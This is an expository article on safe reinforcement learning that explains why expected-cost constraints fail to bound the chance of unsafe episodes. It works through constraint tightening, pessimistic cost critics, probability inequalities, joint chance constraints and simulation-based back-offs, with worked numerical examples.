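# Constraint tightening and pessimistic cost critics: from expected-cost limits to high-probability safety guarantees

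## What an expected-cost limit promises and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Because reward alone is a poor guide when the agent can also do damage, constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records harm or rule-breaking at each step, such as a robot brushing an obstacle, a vehicle exceeding the speed limit, or a language model giving a harmful answer. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping cost under a limit. In most of the literature, that limit applies to the average over many runs, so an agent can meet it even if the cost of some runs is far above the limit.

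Constraint tightening and pessimistic cost critics both leave room for this. Constraint tightening means training the agent against a stricter limit than the one that applies. A pessimistic cost critic is a learned predictor of future cost, designed to err on the high side. What either can achieve depends on exactly what the ordinary expected-cost limit covers.

### The constrained Markov decision process

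The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, and the usual reference for it is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule for picking: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, and its cost $C$ is the sum of the costs over its steps. The problem is then

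$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le b .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes that policy $\pi$ might produce, and $b$ is the budget. The requirement on the right is the expected-cost constraint.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use Safety-Gymnasium, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. In the locomotion tasks, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot moves too fast and 0 otherwise, so the budget allows an average of 25 speeding steps per episode.

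Safety limits are set on expected cost mostly because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that expected cost, like expected reward, is a sum over steps, so the two combine into one weighted signal that ordinary algorithms can optimise. The probability that a whole episode stays safe does not split into such a sum. The common algorithms also need a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, and they had no ready formula for the gradient of this probability. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) derived one in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, and they suspect that the lack of a formula is why the field settled on sums.

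### The Lagrangian method

Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the policy's average reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for its average cost. The most common way to solve the problem folds the constraint into the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify one more unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and updating $\lambda$. The update raises $\lambda$ if average cost is above $b$ and lowers it, never below zero, if average cost is below $b$.

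At the solution, either the Lagrange multiplier is zero and the limit has no effect, or the multiplier is positive and average cost equals $b$ exactly. Since risky behaviour usually earns some extra reward, a well-trained agent typically ends up with its average cost at the limit and no margin below it.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the multiplier accumulates past violations and so reacts late. During training, cost therefore overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it. They damped the oscillations by making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and its trend. With neural networks, even the average cost can remain above the limit at the end of training. On one navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming measured mean costs of 47 to 52 for three standard algorithms, where the limit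 was 25.

Nobody knows the true averages, so training relies on estimates. A reward critic is a learned function that predicts future reward from a state and an action, and a cost critic does the same for future cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two symmetrically: the policy should move towards actions with better-than-average reward and away from actions with worse-than-average cost.

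A reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, but a cost critic's absolute values matter because the multiplier update compares estimated cost with the budget $b$. If the true cost is slightly over budget and the estimate slightly under, the multiplier moves in the wrong direction, as *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), critic bias was enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and the remedy was to set the multiplier from the costs of freshly run episodes.

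Critics usually discount future costs, counting each later step a little less, so their estimates can't be compared directly with a budget set on the undiscounted total. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step for 1,000 steps adds up to about 100 in the critic's estimate, while the undiscounted total is 1,000.

### One episode in ten

A policy can satisfy an expected-cost limit and still far exceed the budget in some episodes. Suppose the budget is 25, and a policy incurs no cost in 90% of its episodes and a cost of 200 in the other 10%. Its average cost is 20, so it satisfies the constraint, but one episode in ten has a cost of eight times the budget. A policy that incurs a cost of exactly 20 in every episode has the same average, and the multiplier update treats the two identically because it uses only the average.

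Real trained policies can look much like this. Tetteh and Fleming ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. On a task called PointPush1, one method had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204. That is about the largest gap possible, because when no cost is negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the mean, and only if every other episode has zero cost. The worst-tenth average varied a lot between the three training runs, so 204 is a rough figure. On another task, PointGoal1, the algorithm CPO had a mean of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. The gap can also be much smaller. On the simulated four-legged walker Ant, a standard Lagrangian method had a mean of 2.9 and a worst-tenth average of 6.1.

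A toy problem shows how an average limit lets this happen even with perfect knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), the agent can go left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. With a damage budget of 25, a policy that tracks past damage can go left 25 times and then stop, in every episode. A policy that depends only on the current state can instead go left with probability 25/26 at each step, which makes its average damage exactly 25. If every left move earns the same reward, the two policies collect the same average reward, and both satisfy the expected-cost constraint. The second policy, however, goes over budget in about 36% of its episodes.

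The expected cost averages over starting situations as well as luck. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, use emergency braking as their example. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it starts 30 metres from the obstacle, it will crash under any policy. If it starts 50 metres away, it can stop in time, but a policy that crashes from both distances can still keep the average cost within budget if enough other starts are harmless.

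An expected-cost limit also leaves open when the costs occur. Low-cost early steps can offset high-cost later ones, so an agent may reach a state from which the expected cost is unacceptable even though the expected cost from the start is within the limit. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of a congested computing service. A positive budget is also unsuitable when even one collision is unacceptable because, as Chen and colleagues note, the constraint allows violations in every episode as long as the total stays small enough.

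### The average is itself an estimate

So far we have assumed that the average cost is known. In practice it has to be measured, and a small sample tends to miss rare, high-cost episodes. For example, a policy that costs 200 in 15% of its episodes and nothing otherwise has a true average of 30, which is over budget. In about 40% of 20-episode tests, two or fewer episodes are high-cost, so the measured average is 20 or less and the policy passes. With 100 episodes, it still passes about a quarter of the tests.

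Training makes this worse because the policy seeks out actions with low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only because the critic underestimates the cost. Limits that must hold while the agent is still learning are even harder to guarantee. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the expected cost to stay within the limit at every stage of learning. They prove that it does so with high probability, but they have to assume a starting model with a known error bound and, for every environment consistent with that model, at least one policy whose cost is below the limit by some margin. Without some such prior knowledge, no policy can be certified as safe before it has been tried.

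### Three different guarantees

Variation in cost between episodes and error in the cost estimate require different guarantees, and the literature does not always distinguish the two problems.

| Guarantee | In symbols | Where the chance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The average is within budget | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le b$ | None left: it is true or false of a policy |
| The average is within budget with confidence $1-\eta$ | $\Pr_{\text{data}}(\mathbb{E}[C]\le b)\ge 1-\eta$ | The data used to train or test |
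| A single episode is within budget with probability $1-\delta$ | $\Pr_{\text{episode}}(C\le b)\ge 1-\delta$ | The course of one episode of a fixed policy |

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposes the Seldonian framework, which seeks high confidence that an average stays within a limit. An algorithm in this framework returns an unacceptable solution with probability at most $\eta$ over the random draw of its data. In the paper's diabetes simulation, the algorithm adjusts a patient's insulin rule so that, with high confidence, the new rule does not increase low blood sugar on average, though the patient can still have a bad day. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of guarantee to the average harmfulness of a language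 model's answers. It builds on Safe RLHF, which limits that average without a stated confidence level.

The per-episode requirement is a chance constraint with allowed violation probability $\delta$. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses this constraint directly. Papers on both kinds of guarantee tend to write $\delta$ for the failure rate each guarantee allows, so "safe with probability 95%" can mean either one.

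The difference is easy to see with a standard test. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, release a new policy only if an upper bound on its expected cost is below a threshold. The bound is the measured mean plus $t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measurements, $n$ their number, and $t$ a factor from Student's t-distribution, about 1.65 for 95% confidence and large $n$. (It is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a fair approximation for large $n$.)

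For the policy that costs 200 in one episode out of ten, 100 test episodes with ten bad ones give a mean of 20, a standard deviation of about 60 and a bound of about 30, so the policy fails. With 1,000 episodes in the same proportion, the bound drops to about 23.1 and the policy passes with 95% confidence. With a million, the bound is 20.1. By then the average is known almost exactly, but the next episode still has a 10% chance of going over budget. More data shrinks $\eta$ but doesn't change $\delta$, which is a property of the policy.

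Meeting a chance constraint does not guarantee meeting the expected-cost limit either. A policy with zero cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the rest meets a chance constraint with $\delta$ at 5%, but its average cost is 50, twice the budget.

The violation probability must also be estimated, so a complete guarantee needs both a bound on that probability and a confidence level for the bound. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) requires separate figures for the environment's risk and the uncertainty due to limited observation. Its test counts safe and unsafe episodes and updates a belief about the true safety rate. Starting from a uniform prior, it takes 28 consecutive safe episodes to be 95% confident that at least 90% of episodes are safe, and 298 to be equally confident that at least 99% are. The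 combined probability of misleading data or an unsafe future episode is at most $\delta+\eta$. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) derives a bound of this form for a sequence of policy updates.

### Two levers, and when they are the same

An engineer who wants more caution can shrink the budget or raise the cost estimate. Shrinking the budget by a margin $m$ means training against $b-m$. Raising the estimate means putting a larger number, say $\hat J_C+m$, where the estimated average cost $\hat J_C$ stood. If $m$ is the same for every policy, these are the same operation:

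$$\hat J_C(\pi)+m\le b\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat J_C(\pi)\le b-m .$$

Training is also the same in both cases, because the Lagrangian penalties $\lambda(\hat J_C+m-b)$ and $\lambda(\hat J_C-(b-m))$ are equal. The constant $m$ does not depend on the action, so it does not change how the policy ranks actions for a given $\lambda$. It only makes $\lambda$ start to rise when $\hat J_C$ exceeds $b-m$ rather than $b$. A critic that is pessimistic by the same amount everywhere is therefore equivalent to a smaller budget.

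The effect of the constant depends on where it is added. Adding a small amount $u$ to the cost of every step raises the total by $u$ times the length of the episode. This is again equivalent to a smaller budget if all episodes are equally long, but not if the agent can influence their length, because the added cost gives it a reason to finish early.

Pessimism differs from a change to $b$ only when it is uneven. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and add a multiple of the critics' disagreement to their mean prediction, so the estimate rises most where data is scarce and the agent learns to avoid those places. Pessimism and a lower $b$ both shrink the set of permitted policies, which usually reduces reward. If the margin exceeds the slack (the distance between the budget and the lowest average cost any policy can reach), no policy is permitted.

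Both methods still act on the average cost. If every episode costs either 0 or 200, a budget of 25 allows a violation rate of up to 12.5%. Cutting the budget to 15 lowers that limit to 7.5%, and reaching 1% requires a budget of 2. This conversion depends on knowing that bad episodes cost 200. Without that knowledge, one has to use general probability inequalities to bound the chance of violation from the average, and these require a larger cut.

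## How far a budget must shrink before an average bounds the chance of violation

A limit on average cost also limits the chance of violation, but how strongly depends on what is known about the spread of episode costs. The running example here has a budget of $b=25$ and an allowed violation probability of $\delta=0.05$, so the average must be low enough that at most one episode in twenty costs more than 25.

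### Margins from the mean and the spread

Suppose first that nothing is known except that costs are never negative. If more than 5% of episodes cost 25 or more, those episodes alone add more than $0.05\times 25=1.25$ to the average. An average of 1.25 or less therefore rules this out. This is Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr(C\ge b)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[C]\le \delta b=1.25\ \text{is enough.}$$

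The margin is 23.75, or 95% of the budget. No argument that uses only the mean can give a smaller one. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that the inequality is sharp, meaning that some distribution attains it. Here, that distribution comes from a policy that incurs a cost of 25 in 5% of its episodes and zero in the rest.

Most policies are far from that worst case, so Markov's inequality usually requires a tighter budget than necessary. The Lagrangian policy on Ant has a mean cost of 2.9 and averages 6.1 over its worst tenth of episodes, yet the inequality guarantees only that at most 11.6% of episodes reach 25. On harder tasks, a margin of 23.75 may exceed the slack.

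Knowing the standard deviation $\sigma$ of episode cost helps a great deal. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance:

$$\Pr\big(C-\mathbb{E}[C]\ge \lambda\big)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a distance above the mean, not the Lagrange multiplier. Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives a margin of $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$. At $\delta=0.05$, the margin is $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.36, standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 3, the margin is 13.08 and the average may be as high as 11.92, nearly ten times what Markov's inequality allows.

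*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds a training algorithm on this inequality and notes that no bound using only the mean and variance can be tighter. In the example, the worst case is a policy whose cost is about 11.2 in 95% of episodes and 25 in the other 5%. The same factor appears in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (2026), which limits the chance that too many members of a group are in an unsafe region at once.

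The standard deviation $\sigma$ depends on the policy, so training can change it. A fixed budget of 11.92 is valid only while $\sigma$ stays at 3 or below. The policy that incurs a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten has a standard deviation of 60, which would require a margin of about 260. The mean and standard deviation are also estimates, so the margin accounts for $\delta$ but does not change the confidence error $\eta$.

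If episode costs follow a normal distribution, the factor drops from 4.36 to 1.645, and the average may reach about 20.07. This assumption is much stronger than the one behind the earlier t-test, because the cost of each episode must be normally distributed, not just the mean of many, and collecting more data does not change the distribution of episode costs. Costs that are mostly near zero but occasionally very large do not fit a normal distribution well. If the assumption is wrong, a policy with a mean of 20.07 and a standard deviation of 3 can exceed the budget in up to 27% of episodes, by Cantelli's inequality.

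A weaker assumption is that the cost is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale $\kappa$. The margin is then $\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$, or about $2.45\kappa$ when $\delta = 0.05$.

| Assumption about episode cost | Largest average allowed | With $b=25$, $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative (Markov) | $\delta b$ | 1.25 |
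| Standard deviation $\sigma=3$ (Cantelli) | $b-\sigma\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ | 11.92 |
| Sub-Gaussian with scale $\kappa=3$ | $b-\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 17.66 |
| Normal with $\sigma=3$ | $b-1.645\,\sigma$ | 20.07 |

The difference between 1.25 and 20.07 comes entirely from the assumptions. That is one reason to measure the margin by simulation instead of deriving it. Another is that the spread of a trained policy's cost is hard to predict.

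### Why Hoeffding's bound does not apply along a trajectory

An episode's cost is a sum of many small terms, and sums of many small terms tend to stay close to their mean. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. For $T$ independent terms, each between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(C-\mathbb{E}[C]\ge\lambda\big)\le e^{-2\lambda^2/T}.$$

For an episode of 100 steps and $\delta=0.05$, this gives a margin of 12.24. An average of 12.76 would therefore seem to be enough, even if the standard deviation is unknown.

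But the steps of an episode are not independent. A robot moving too fast at one step will probably still be moving too fast at the next. In the extreme case, a policy speeds at all 100 steps in 12.76% of its episodes and never in the others. Each step's cost lies between 0 and 1 and the average episode cost is 12.76, as required. Yet the policy breaks the budget in 12.76% of episodes instead of 5%.

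Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, derive versions of the inequality for dependent steps. They bound total reward, but the same mathematics covers cost. Their proofs rewrite the total as a sum of surprises. Each surprise is the change in the predicted total when the next state becomes known, and its average is zero given everything that came before. Inequalities of the Azuma–Hoeffding type apply to such sums, but the margin now depends on how large a surprise can be. A step that adds at most 1 to the cost can change the prediction for the rest of the episode by far more. In the speeding example, the first step reveals whether the episode will cost 0 or 100, so the bound becomes useless.

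Even if step costs were independent, Hoeffding's margin could be too large to use. With 1,000 steps, as in Safety-Gymnasium, it is 38.7, which is more than the whole budget. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to averages over independent episodes, but there it bounds the error in the estimated mean, which $\eta$ accounts for.

### When the cost marks a failure

An average cost is far more informative when cost records only failures. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and every other event has a cost of 0. Each episode's total cost is then 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. Limiting the expected cost to 0.05 is therefore the same as the chance constraint that limits the probability of a collision to 0.05, and no extra margin is needed.

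This holds only if the critic does not discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 500 steps into the episode counts as 0.0066 of a collision, so late failures barely affect the estimate.

Many tasks do not end at the first failure. A drone can drift too close to a wall, come back and carry on, and the usual cost then counts unsafe steps. The average number of unsafe steps is an upper bound on the chance of at least one, because every unsafe episode contributes at least 1. The bound is looser when unsafe stretches last longer. If one episode in twenty is unsafe and each of those has 40 unsafe steps, the average is 2, while the probability of failure is 5%. To bring the average down to 0.05 with stretches of the same length, the policy must fail in no more than one episode in 800.

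### How risk adds up over actions

A small risk per action can become a large risk per episode. If every action has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one failure in 500 actions is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39 .$$

To keep the episode's risk at 5%, each action may carry a risk of only about 0.01%.

The simplest way to set such a limit without assuming independence is the union bound (Boole's inequality). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each of $T$ steps is unsafe with probability at most $\delta/T$, the whole episode is unsafe with probability at most $\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$ and $T=500$, the limit for each step is again 0.01%.

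When steps are independent, the union bound is only slightly loose. A 0.01% risk at each of 500 steps produces an episode risk of 4.88%, and the bound gives 5%. The bound is much looser when failures cluster, because it counts an episode once for every unsafe step in it. A robot controlled 100 times a second records one second of contact as 100 failures. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, describe the approximation as conservative, especially over long horizons. Allotting the same share of risk to every step is stricter still, because it stops the agent from taking most of its risk at the one narrow passage where doing so is worthwhile.

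Limiting the sum instead of each term removes that second restriction. The expected number of unsafe steps must then be at most $\delta$, which is an ordinary expected-cost constraint that standard algorithms can handle. The proof that this constraint guarantees safety over the whole trajectory goes back to *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019).

Chen and colleagues bounded the reward lost by using the summed constraint instead of constraining the failure probability directly. The loss is at most about $\delta$ times the Lagrange multiplier of the stricter problem, provided the policy class can represent every policy. The bound is small on easy tasks, where the multiplier is small, but it need not shrink in proportion to $\delta$, because the multiplier can grow as the constraint tightens. In their simulated navigation tasks, policies trained with the direct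 constraint earned more reward than those trained with the summed one at the same measured level of safety.

### The summed cost on real robots

In November 2026, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues applied the summed version to hardware in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, training policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their algorithm starts with the update proposed by PPO, a widely used method for improving policies in small steps. If that update would violate the estimated safety constraint, the algorithm replaces it with the closest update that satisfies it.

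Their theory covers a direct constraint on the probability that an entire episode stays safe. In practice that constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because one yes-or-no signal per episode gives the agent little information about which action was at fault. They therefore used a cost at every step. With $T$ steps in an episode, an unsafe state has a cost of $1-\delta/T$ and a safe state has a cost of $-\delta/T$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. The small credits add up to at most $\delta$, so this is equivalent to the union-bound constraint. They also shrink the credit for safe states near the boundary to encourage the robot to keep its distance. This can only raise the cost, so the guarantee still holds.

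Discounting weakens it, however. If the discounted total is at most zero, the chance of an unsafe episode is at most $\rho\,\delta$ instead of $\delta$, where

$$\rho=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-k}$$

and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For a fixed episode length, $\rho$ approaches 1 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But the robots trained with $\gamma=0.99$, and that is not close enough. A humanoid episode lasts 10 seconds at 50 steps a second, so $T$ is 500 and $\rho$ is about 30. With their $\delta$ of 0.1, the formula bounds the probability of failure by 3, which is no bound at all. The drone's episodes have 1,000 steps, and $\rho$ is about 2,300. Keeping $\rho$ near 1.1 over 500 steps would take a discount factor of about 0.9996.

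Mestres and colleagues give a tightened version that restores the exact guarantee by dividing the allotment $\delta/T$ by $\rho$. This is hard to use at $\gamma=0.99$, because the humanoid's discounted share of unsafe steps would have to stay below about one in 150,000, and the drone's below about one in 46 million. Each update of the drone policy draws on roughly 197,000 simulated steps, far too few to measure such a rate. The experiments used the cost without this correction.

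A separate margin covers estimation error. If the starting policy is safe, the theory bounds how far the policy can exceed the constraint during training, with high probability over the training data. Tightening the constraint by that bound ensures, with the same confidence, that the original constraint is met exactly. But the bound includes the bias of the cost estimates, which has no known tight value, and it requires more episodes per update as the number of policy parameters grows. The experiments used fewer episodes than required, and they estimated the constraint from stretches of 24 or 32 steps, while the proof uses whole episodes.

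So the robot results are evidence about the method but don't test the guarantee. In simulation, over five training runs per task, the humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer unsafe episodes than under plain PPO. The limits included a minimum body height of 0.4 metres for squatting and a maximum of 0.2 metres for crawling. On squatting, the algorithm was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO at a very similar reward, and it was both safer and better rewarded than the older algorithm CPO. Plain PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight varied by task and nobody could know it in advance.

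The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The drone stayed inside its arena and avoided obstacles, including some that flew towards it. These hardware runs were demonstrations without a measured failure rate, so we cannot tell from them whether the chance of failure was below 5% or 10%.

### Remembering whether the episode is still safe

The looseness of the union bound comes from counting every unsafe step, and a little memory removes it. A requirement on the probability that the whole trajectory stays safe is known in control theory as a joint chance constraint. It resists step-by-step methods because the effect of an action on the final verdict depends on what happened earlier. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues added one bit to the state. It starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation. The expected value of the bit at the end is then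 exactly the probability of a safe episode:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{final bit}]=\Pr(\text{every step is safe}).$$

The joint chance constraint is again a constraint on an average, this time without any margin. The best policy chooses at random, once at the start, between two deterministic policies.

Enforcing the constraint exactly can produce a policy that skips the task as often as the constraint allows. Suppose a delivery robot must reach its target safely with probability at least 60% while using as little energy as possible. A trajectory that never leaves the start uses almost no energy, so the optimal policy takes a long, safe route in about 60% of episodes and stays at the start in the rest. The permitted 40% of failures does not improve the deliveries that succeed.

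*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective so that only safe trajectories count towards energy use. This requires a second memory, a running total of the energy used so far. If the objective ignored only unsafe trajectories, the agent could improve its score by crashing whenever an episode's energy use became high. The method therefore also leaves out safe trajectories whose energy use passes a threshold, and does not count them towards the required 60%.

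They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had 15 steps to reach a target among obstacles, with 1,000 runs per policy. In a layout with a narrow gap, the standard policy's failed runs used an average of 0.68 units of energy, because the vehicle barely moved, and its successful runs used 16.23. Under the new objective, failed runs averaged 6.75 and successful runs 14.31. The vehicle now took its risks in the gap, where they shortened the trip. Successful runs also used less energy in the other three layouts, though in the simplest one the average fell only from 16.38 to 16.23.

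Tightening is still needed here, to correct for the error from discretization. They computed the policy on a grid over the continuous state space, and the real safety probability can fall below the computed one by an amount that they bound. Raising the target by that bound restores the guarantee, as long as the raised target stays below 100%. A finer grid makes the correction smaller, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Two position coordinates and the energy total already required 50 × 50 × 225 cells.

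Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but its safety reward arrives only at the end of an episode, much like the signal that stalled learning on the robots. The researchers first trained for maximum safety from random starting points, then relaxed the policy. Training took 91 to 132 minutes, and in three of the four layouts the successful runs used more energy than those of the grid method. In the layout with the gap, the learned policy never used it.

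A budget of 25 needs more than one bit of memory because the agent must track how much of the budget is left, as in the earlier toy problem. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* handles $\delta$ by adding the remaining budget, rounded to a grid, to the state and counting an episode as a violation if the remainder falls below zero within a fixed number of steps. To handle $\eta$, it estimates the violation probability on fresh episodes after training and accepts the policy only if an upper confidence bound is at most $\delta$. Otherwise it returns "unresolved".

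### Limiting the realised cost of each decision

The two errors are separated most clearly in a simpler setting, the contextual bandit, where the agent sees a situation, takes one action, observes a reward and a cost, and starts afresh. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) uses drug dosing as its main example, where the situation is the patient's medical data, the action is the dose, and the cost is toxicity. Earlier methods kept the expected toxicity of each dose below a threshold. The paper's method requires the realised toxicity, which the patient actually experiences, to stay below the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

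The difference matters because a larger dose raises both the average toxicity and its spread. In their model a known, increasing function $g$ of the dose scales both, and the condition for a permitted dose is

$$g(\text{dose})\Big(\text{mean toxicity at full dose}+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\le \text{threshold}.$$

The second term in the brackets is the sub-Gaussian margin from the table. Because $g$ multiplies this term, the margin grows with the dose. A fixed cut in the threshold could not reproduce that growth.

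The mean toxicity is unknown, so the algorithm replaces it with the highest value consistent with the data so far, at a separate confidence level. This pessimistic estimate approaches the true mean as data from similar patients accumulate, while the margin for $\delta$ stays the same. The algorithm doesn't need to be given a safe dose beforehand, because a dose of zero is always safe and the assumed limits on toxicity permit a small positive dose.

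In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the realised cost exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds. A baseline that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24%, depending on the threshold. Part of that gap arises because the algorithm is more cautious than $\delta$ requires. If the noise is normal, a sub-Gaussian margin set for 5% produces violations about 0.7% of the time, and the pessimistic estimate lowers the rate further. The theoretical limit on lost reward does not include the reward lost by keeping the margin, because it compares the algorithm with an ideal one that knows the true averages but must keep the same margin.

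The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time. With $\delta=0.05$ per patient, 500 patients could include 25 violations. To keep the chance of any violation among the 500 at 5%, we can use the union bound to set each patient's limit at 0.01%, which raises the margin from 2.45 to 4.29 times the noise scale. With tails this light, a risk limit 500 times stricter requires a margin only 1.75 times as large. Under Markov's inequality, the same change would divide the permitted average by 500.

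## Setting the margin by simulation

Each formula in the previous section requires some fact about the spread of episode costs that nobody knows in advance for a neural-network policy. An engineer with a simulator can instead train a policy with some margin, run it a thousand times, count the runs that break a limit, and widen the margin if there are too many.

Chemical engineers, who usually call a margin a back-off, turned this idea into a complete training method. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note that constraints holding only in expectation are typically insufficient for engineering systems. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, instead directly targeted the probability that a whole production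 run stays within every limit.

### Train, simulate, tighten, retrain

A batch process runs for a fixed time under several limits at once, for example a maximum concentration and a minimum nutrient level. Let $g_j(x_t)$ be the amount by which the state $x_t$ exceeds limit $j$ at step $t$, with negative values meaning that the limit holds. The largest exceedance in the episode, and the requirement on it, are

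$$X=\max_{j,t}\, g_j(x_t),\qquad \Pr(X\le 0)\ge 1-\delta .$$

This is a joint chance constraint. $X$ replaces the episode's cost and zero replaces the budget, but because $X$ is a maximum and not a sum, staying well below the limit at one step can't make up for exceeding it at another.

Training begins with a penalty for exceeding a limit but no margin. If output is highest at the limit, a policy trained this way tends to operate right at it, and random variation then causes many runs to exceed it.

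The next step is to simulate this policy many times and set a first back-off for each limit and each time step. It is the gap between a high quantile of the simulated values and their mean:

$$\varepsilon_{j,t}=Q_{1-\delta}\big(g_j(x_t)\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[g_j(x_t)\big].$$

Suppose a tank must stay at or below 100 degrees and $\delta$ is 1%. At hour ten, the simulated temperatures average 98 degrees and their 99th percentile is 103. The back-off is the difference, 5 degrees, so the next round of training uses a limit of 95 at hour ten. If the average settles at 95 and the spread stays the same, 99% of runs will be within the real limit at that hour.

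The first back-offs are only a starting point, because the risks at different hours and under different limits add up over an episode, and retraining changes the spread the back-offs were based on.

The method therefore retrains with the back-offs, simulates the new policy, and counts the runs that meet every original limit. It uses the count to compute $F_{LB}$, a lower confidence bound on the probability of a safe episode. A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation then adjusts the back-offs, and the cycle repeats. The procedure fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate to the results so far and uses it to choose the next back-offs to try, which suits a problem where every trial requires training a whole policy. Petsagkourakis and colleagues started from five policies and allowed at most 13 further iterations.

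The search minimises the squared gap $(F_{LB}-(1-\delta))^2$, so it penalises a policy for being too safe as much as for being too risky. This is reasonable because unneeded safety usually reduces output. But the search may stop once the squared gap is below 0.0001, when the bound could still be nearly 0.01 short of the target. With a target of 99%, the procedure could accept a policy certified at just over 98%, which allows almost twice the intended violation probability. If the guarantee is required, the search should stop only when the bound is at or above the target.

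### What a thousand runs can establish

Each simulated run either meets every limit or fails, so the number of failures in $n$ independent runs follows a binomial distribution. This holds for any distribution of costs, including heavy-tailed ones, and for any dependence between the steps within a run.

The bound on the violation probability is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper bound $\bar p$ is the solution of

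$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{n-i}=\eta ,$$

and $F_{LB}$ is $1-\bar p$. At a violation rate of $\bar p$, a result as good as the observed one would occur with probability only $\eta$, and at any higher rate it would be rarer still.

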